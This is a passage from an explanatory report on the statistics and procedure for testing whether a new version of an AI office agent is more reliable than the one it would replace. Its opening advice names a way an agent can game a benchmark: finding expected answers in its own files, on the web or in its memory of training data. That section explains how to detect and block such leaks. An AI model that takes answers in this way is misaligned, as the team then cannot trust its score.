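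2. **Withhold the answers.** The agent's files should contain the request and nothing else about the task. Before each batch, a script can search everything the agent can open for the expected values, the benchmark's name and words such as "expected" or "decoy". Some hits will be legitimate, since the Meridian data have to contain the correct exchange rate, but a file that already contains $156,000 needs an explanation.

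3. **Limit the network.** The default block that keeps a test from reaching real services also protects against leaks. Unlike a list of forbidden sites, it covers new copies of a public benchmark. If a task needs the web, the team can supply saved pages. This removes some realism, and the published score should say so.

4. **Change the answer.** A second version of the task, like those that catch lucky guesses, can also expose a leak. If the newer exchange rate is 1.25, the Meridian deal is worth $150,000, and an agent that still reports $156,000 has taken the figure from somewhere other than the current data. This also works against answers that a model remembers from training, which no network rule can block.

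5. **Read trajectories, including those of successful runs.** The review that finds faulty tasks can look for leaks at the same time. A correct value that appears before the agent has opened the record containing it is a good place to start.

### Settings to publish with a score

A reader can't judge a difference between two scores without knowing how the setups differed. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that covers the limits on each run, the tools, what the model sees, the rules for retrying and stopping, the logs, the checks on the agent's output, and its permissions. A test of business services also needs entries for the model's provider, the simulated data and the treatment of spoiled runs, because these affect the score too.

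| Area | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, type of interface, reasoning effort, temperature and output limit |
| Fallbacks and refusals | Names of other models used, their share of tasks and cost, and how refusals counted |
| Agent harness | Version, instructions, retry rules, context window, and what it drops or summarizes |
| Tools | Descriptions, number of tools, search method and results per search |
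| Environment | Versions of the services and starting data, the simulated date, guaranteed resources and hard limits |
| Limits | Steps, time, spending, and how many runs were active at once |
| Access | Permitted network addresses, readable files and permissions in each service |
| Spoiled runs | Number for each agent, causes, and whether the team repeated, dropped or failed them |
| Grader | Version, any judge model, and the model that plays the user if there is one |
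| Runs | Tasks, runs per task, dates and times |

The evaluation harness already saves the version of each component with every run. It should save the other settings in the same file, because people forget the ones they never changed. The file should also record what happened during the run, because the requested configuration doesn't show whether a provider ignored the reasoning setting or an agent never used its assigned tools.

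Publishing the settings lets readers see what a fair comparison has to hold fixed, though it doesn't make two setups comparable. To compare harnesses, *MedicalHarness* (2026) keeps the tasks, model version, serving software, context window, deadline and random seeds the same. It lets prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping vary because they belong to the harness. If a new release changes both the model and the harness, the team can't tell from the settings file which one changed the score. To find out, it has to run the old and new models with both the old and new harnesses.

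## Deciding whether a new version is more reliable

Suppose a team has deployed an office agent and can replace it with a new version. On the team's 400 tasks, with one run each, the current version passes 60% and the new one 63%. Before switching, the team needs to know whether the gain is real, which part of the new version produced it, and whether it will carry over to live work. The team can answer these questions only if it makes the important choices before the first run.

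### What to fix in advance

A written plan should settle six things:

1. the tasks and the version of the grader;
2. one main measure, such as the success rate, with consistency and grave errors as separate conditions;
3. the smallest gain that would justify the cost of switching, for example three points;
4. the number of runs;
5. the treatment of runs that the infrastructure spoils;
6. the decision that will follow from each possible result.

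The team then alternates the two versions task by task, and a random draw decides which one goes first each time.

Plans usually change, so the team should also publish what it changed. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered a plan for testing five models in three harnesses, then listed the departures from it. For example, the models ran without extended reasoning to save money, and one harness had different tools from the other two. A reader can therefore see that comparisons with that harness are less certain.

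### How dropping failed runs can create a gain

Suppose the current and new versions each pass 240 of 400 runs, and a slow server cut off 20 of each version's failed runs. The team reads the new version's failed runs to learn what went wrong, finds the 20 that the server cut off, and drops them. The new version now scores 240 out of 380, or 63%. Nobody read the current version's failures, so its score stays at 60%, and the new version appears three points better even though the two are equally good.

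A script should apply the rule for identifying spoiled runs to every run, not just the failures, because spoiled runs can also pass. It should use the server logs, not the grader's verdict. The team then repeats the spoiled runs. If a repeated run still can't finish, the team leaves that task out for both versions and also publishes a score that counts the missing run as a failure.

Those two scores can differ a lot. In Starace's experiment, a software fault stopped many runs of Claude Opus 4.7, mostly in the two harnesses that plan before acting. The gap between Opus's best and worst harness depended on how those runs counted:

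| Runs stopped by the fault | Gap on easier tasks | Gap on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 13 points | 14 points |
| Left out | 3 points | 28 points |

Counting the planning harnesses' stopped runs as wrong halved their measured lead on the harder tasks and exaggerated the simple harness's lead on the easier ones. Starace repeated runs that had ended in an error but never runs with a wrong answer.

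### Comparing the versions task by task

Both versions did the same 400 tasks, so the team can compare them on each one:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 222 | 18 |
| Current version fails | 30 | 130 |

The 352 tasks with the same result for both don't help to decide which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 48. If the versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to favor one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

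$$\frac{(30-18)^2}{30+18} = 3,$$

which gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. Equally good versions would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit. Calculating the coin tosses exactly gives 0.11. *NeutronGym* (2026), a test of designing scientific instruments, uses the exact form throughout because the approximation is unreliable when few tasks differ. By that form, the new version would have needed a split of 32 to 16.

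The team should publish the number of newly solved tasks and the number of newly failed tasks, as well as the net gain. A net gain of 12 tasks is strong evidence if it comes from 12 newly solved and none newly failed, but very weak evidence if it comes from 112 newly solved and 100 newly failed.

An interval is more useful than the *p*-value. The three-point gain has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 6.4. If the team had treated the two scores as separate samples instead of paired ones, the standard error would have been twice as large.

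The two versions differ on 12% of tasks, and rerunning the same agent can change as many results, so the 30 newly solved tasks should not be presented as things the new version has learned to do. Liu and Han compared pairs of harnesses twice. On 12 tasks, the two harnesses got different results both times, but the same harness did better both times on only five of those tasks.

### Paired tests on repeated runs

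A team that runs each task several times has to choose what to compare. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran 361 desktop tasks three times before and after various changes, and applied two tests.

The first is McNemar's test, with a task counted as solved only if all three runs succeed. The second is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also registers partial improvements. For each task it takes the change in the number of successes, ranks the changes by size while ignoring their direction, and adds up the ranks of the improvements. For example, suppose that four tasks change by +1, +1, −1 and +3. The three changes of one share rank 2 and the largest gets rank 4, so the improvements have 8 of the 10 rank points. (Four tasks are far too few for a conclusion, of course.)

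The two tests can disagree:

| Model and change | Net change in tasks solved all three times | Average change in successes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5, clearer instructions | +9 | +0.14 (significant) |
| Kimi 2.5, with a plan based on earlier runs | +19 (significant) | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, clearer instructions | +22 (significant) | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, cosmetic changes to the desktop | −20 (significant) | −0.08 (significant) |

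With clearer instructions, Kimi succeeded more often, but many of the extra successes were on tasks it still failed some of the time. With a plan, it gained few successes overall but solved more tasks in all three attempts. A company that leaves the agent unattended cares most about the test that counts tasks solved every time, while one that checks every result may prefer the test that counts all successes. The team should choose a test beforehand, because accepting whichever one comes out significant raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

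The last row suggests that even small differences in setup can affect the results. The only changes were to things like the wallpaper, cursor size and time zone, and one of the three runs still used the original desktop.

To estimate the size of the gain, the team can subtract the current version's success rate on each task from the new version's, then average the differences. The team can calculate the standard error from the spread of these differences across tasks, using the same method as for a single score.

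### How many runs the comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real gain of a given size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises calculating it before running the test. If the new version really is three points better, a single run of 400 tasks will show a significant gain only about 40% of the time. The *p*-value of 0.08 is therefore poor evidence against the new version.

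Low power also inflates the gains that reach significance. In this example, an observed gain must be at least 3.4 points to be significant, so any significant gain overstates the true gain of three points.

Repeated runs help as far as the disagreement between versions is due to chance. Suppose that chance accounts for 0.10 of the 0.12 disagreement and lasting differences on particular tasks for 0.02. With *M* tasks and *n* runs of each per version, the smallest gain that the team will detect 80% of the time is roughly

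$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.02+0.10/n}{M}}.$$

| Runs per task and version | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time, 400 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points |

Five runs per task are enough to detect the three-point gain in the plan. That makes 4,000 runs in all, which cost about $6,800 at the earlier price of $1.69 per run. Reaching the same statistical power with one run per task would take about 650 more tasks, which would cost $390,000 to write.

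Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, at the rate of disagreement they observed, even the largest possible difference would have less than an 80% chance of being detected. A significant result from one run can also stop being significant when more runs are included. In one comparison on their larger set of tasks, two harnesses were level in the first run and a significant 3.4 points apart in the second. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

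Sometimes the team only wants to know that a cheaper version isn't worse. To establish that, the interval for the change in reliability has to exclude any loss larger than the team would accept, and a nonsignificant difference isn't enough.

### Picking the best of many variants

A team that tries ten variants and keeps the one with the highest score will usually overestimate how good it is. Suppose all ten are as good as the current version. With 400 tasks and one run each, the variance assumed above gives each score a run-to-run error of 1.1 points, and the highest-scoring variant will look about 1.7 points better than it is.

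The solution is to choose the winning version with one set of runs and measure its gain with another. The rule for which runs count should likewise be set before seeing the results. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) regraded the stored runs of Leni, a company's office agent, on 165 tasks from the general-assistant test GAIA. Counting the last completed attempt at each task, a rule chosen in advance, gave a score of 75.2%. Counting a task as solved if any stored run had succeeded gave 83.0%.

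Testing many pairs of agents has a similar problem, so the Holm correction requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *GameEngineBench* (2026) compared all 55 pairs of 11 configurations. Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 failed, and Opus solved five that Fable failed. The *p*-value for that result is 0.003 on its own but 0.070 after the correction, so it counts as a tie. A team that has planned only one comparison, between the current version and one candidate, doesn't need this correction.

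Checking the results as they arrive also counts as repeated testing. If a team tests after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, it will find a difference between identical versions about 14% of the time.

### Separating the model from the harness

If both the model and the harness are new, the team compares four scores. Here are three possible outcomes:

| Combination | No interaction | Positive interaction | Negative interaction |
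|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old harness | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| New model, old harness | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Old model, new harness | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| New model, new harness | 61% | 66% | 56% |

In the first outcome, the new model adds three points in either harness and the new harness adds six points with either model, so the model accounts for three of the nine points. Crediting the whole gain to the model would overstate its effect threefold.

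In the other two outcomes, the effect of the model depends on the harness. This is called an interaction, and its size is

$$\text{both} - \text{new model alone} - \text{new harness alone} + \text{neither}.$$

For the second outcome, the interaction is 66 − 55 − 58 + 52 = 5 points. Those five points come from making both changes together, so there is no single correct way to divide the 14-point gain between the model and the harness. In the third outcome, the interaction is −5 points. The full upgrade still beats the current version by four points, but changing only the harness and keeping the old model would do better, which a comparison of just the current version and the full upgrade would not show.

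Interactions between a model and its test setup can be large enough to reverse a decision. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three models' output, a Qwen model solved 20 fewer tasks in all three runs, while OpenCUA solved 20 more. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) offers much weaker evidence. It found that one harness tripled the gap between two Claude models on customer-service tasks, but it ran each combination of model and harness only once on 15 tasks, and the gap with ordinary tool calling was a single task.

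Interactions are also harder to detect than gains because their standard error is about 1.4 times that of a simple comparison between two versions. A test of 400 tasks with five runs would reliably detect only interactions of about four points or more.

Past results can't replace this test. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that model effects ranged over 45 points across its benchmarks, and harness effects over nine. *Terminal Agents* (2026) found no significant difference between two variants of one model in any of six comparisons, but found several significant differences between harnesses. The first result includes very weak and very strong models, so a company choosing between successive versions is closer to the second case.

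A component's published share of the variation in scores can differ from its share of the gain. *MedicalHarness* divides the variation between model, harness, interaction and repeated runs by squaring their effects. In the first outcome above, this calculation would attribute 80% of the variation between the four scores to the harness, although the harness contributed only two-thirds of the gain.

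### Confirming the gain on new services and in live use

Developers tune a new version on the services they can see, so the team should keep some services hidden from them and use those for a single comparison of the two versions. If 80 further tasks use the hidden services and each task is run five times, the standard error of the gain is about 2.2 points, or more if tasks on the same service fail together. A small gain would therefore be weak evidence of improvement, but a loss of five points would be a good reason to stop.

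The next step is to run the new version beside the current one without letting it act. Both get the same live request, but only the current version does the work. The new one reads from a copy of the data taken when the request arrived, and the harness records its changes without sending them. Reading the live data would spoil the comparison, because the current version may already have changed it, for example by marking a deal as won. If the two versions propose different changes in 160 of 2,000 jobs, a person checks all 160 and a random sample of the rest, where both versions may have made the same mistake. This method can't show how a customer would have answered the new version's email.

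A limited release tests the new version on live jobs. The team sends it a small, random share of jobs, starting with those whose changes are easy to reverse, and prepares a way to switch back immediately. Each live job happens only once, so the team can't compare both versions on the same job, as it could in a paired test. Telling 93% success from 90% then takes about 1,350 jobs per version. Checking all 2,700 by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 225 hours.

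Most teams will check fewer jobs and should concentrate on the costly ones. Take 5,000 live jobs:

| Kind of job | Jobs | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Messages to customers | 400 | 100 | 6 | 24 |
| Everything else | 4,500 | 100 | 1 | 45 |

The checkers found errors in 2.7% of the jobs they read, but the estimate for all jobs is 70 errors, or 1.4%. That total is rough because the one error in the last row counts as 45. The number of wrong payments is exact if the checkers were paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing reviewers' attention by occasionally showing them a wrong but harmless action, blocking it before it takes effect, and counting how many they catch.

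How well test scores predict live results is uncertain. Hsu and colleagues list the step from test to production as a limitation of their proposal and leave open which measures best predict real incidents. The nearest evidence is indirect. Models did worse on real users' requests than on generated ones, and simulated customers were more cooperative than people. The comparison between two versions still holds if live work lowers both success rates equally, but it can mislead if one version loses more than the other. A team can collect its own evidence by recording the predicted gain before each release and comparing it with the live result. If the test picks the better version in five releases out of five, luck is an unlikely explanation, since guessing would do that only 3% of the time.

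### Setting a release rule

Hsu and colleagues circulated their proposal for banks and other financial firms as a working draft. A firm would state what an agent may do, on which kind of work, with how much autonomy and under which controls. It would set minimum levels, called floors, before the test. An agent that failed a safety floor would not be approved, however good its average was. For an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime, one floor forbids invented facts in its written accounts. The draft gives few numerical levels, so each firm has to choose its own.

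For the office agent, the rule and the results might look like this:

| Measure | Minimum level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 80% | 86% (83% to 89%) |
| Consistency | Lower end of the interval for pass^5 at least 60% | 66% (61% to 71%) |
| Grave errors | None in the test or in the first 1,000 live jobs | One wrong payment |

The new version fails despite its good scores. (Even with no failures in 1,000 independent jobs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.) Instead of rejecting the version completely, the team can remove the agent's access to payments and test the narrower version against the same floors.

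Unlike a set of minimum scores, a single combined score can rank any number of versions and lets a large gain on one measure make up for a trivial shortfall on another. With a minimum of 80%, a version that scores 79.9% fails and one that scores 80.1% passes. Requiring several minimums can also reject a good agent by chance. A version with a 90% chance of meeting each of three independent minimums meets all three only 73% of the time.

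The trouble is in the weights. Suppose that the true rates are these:

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 82% | 86% |
| pass^5 | 62% | 66% |
| Runs without a grave error | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Plain average | 81.3% | 84.0% |

The new version has the better plain average, although over 10,000 jobs it would make ten grave errors and the current version one. Expected cost is a better combined score. If an ordinary failure costs $5 and a grave error an extra $2,000, failures cost $1.10 per job with the current version and $2.70 with the new one. But if a grave error costs only $200 extra, failures cost $0.92 per job with the current version and $0.90 with the new one. The ranking therefore depends on the cost of a grave error, which few companies know well and which may include the effects of a regulator's reaction or the loss of a customer.

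Separate floors are therefore the safer way to decide which versions may run. Expected cost can then help the team choose among the versions that clear every floor, as long as the team publishes the costs it assumed.

Approval also needs an end date. In the draft's two worked examples, it lasts one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. If a provider updates the model behind the agent, the team has a new version to test, even if the team itself changed nothing.
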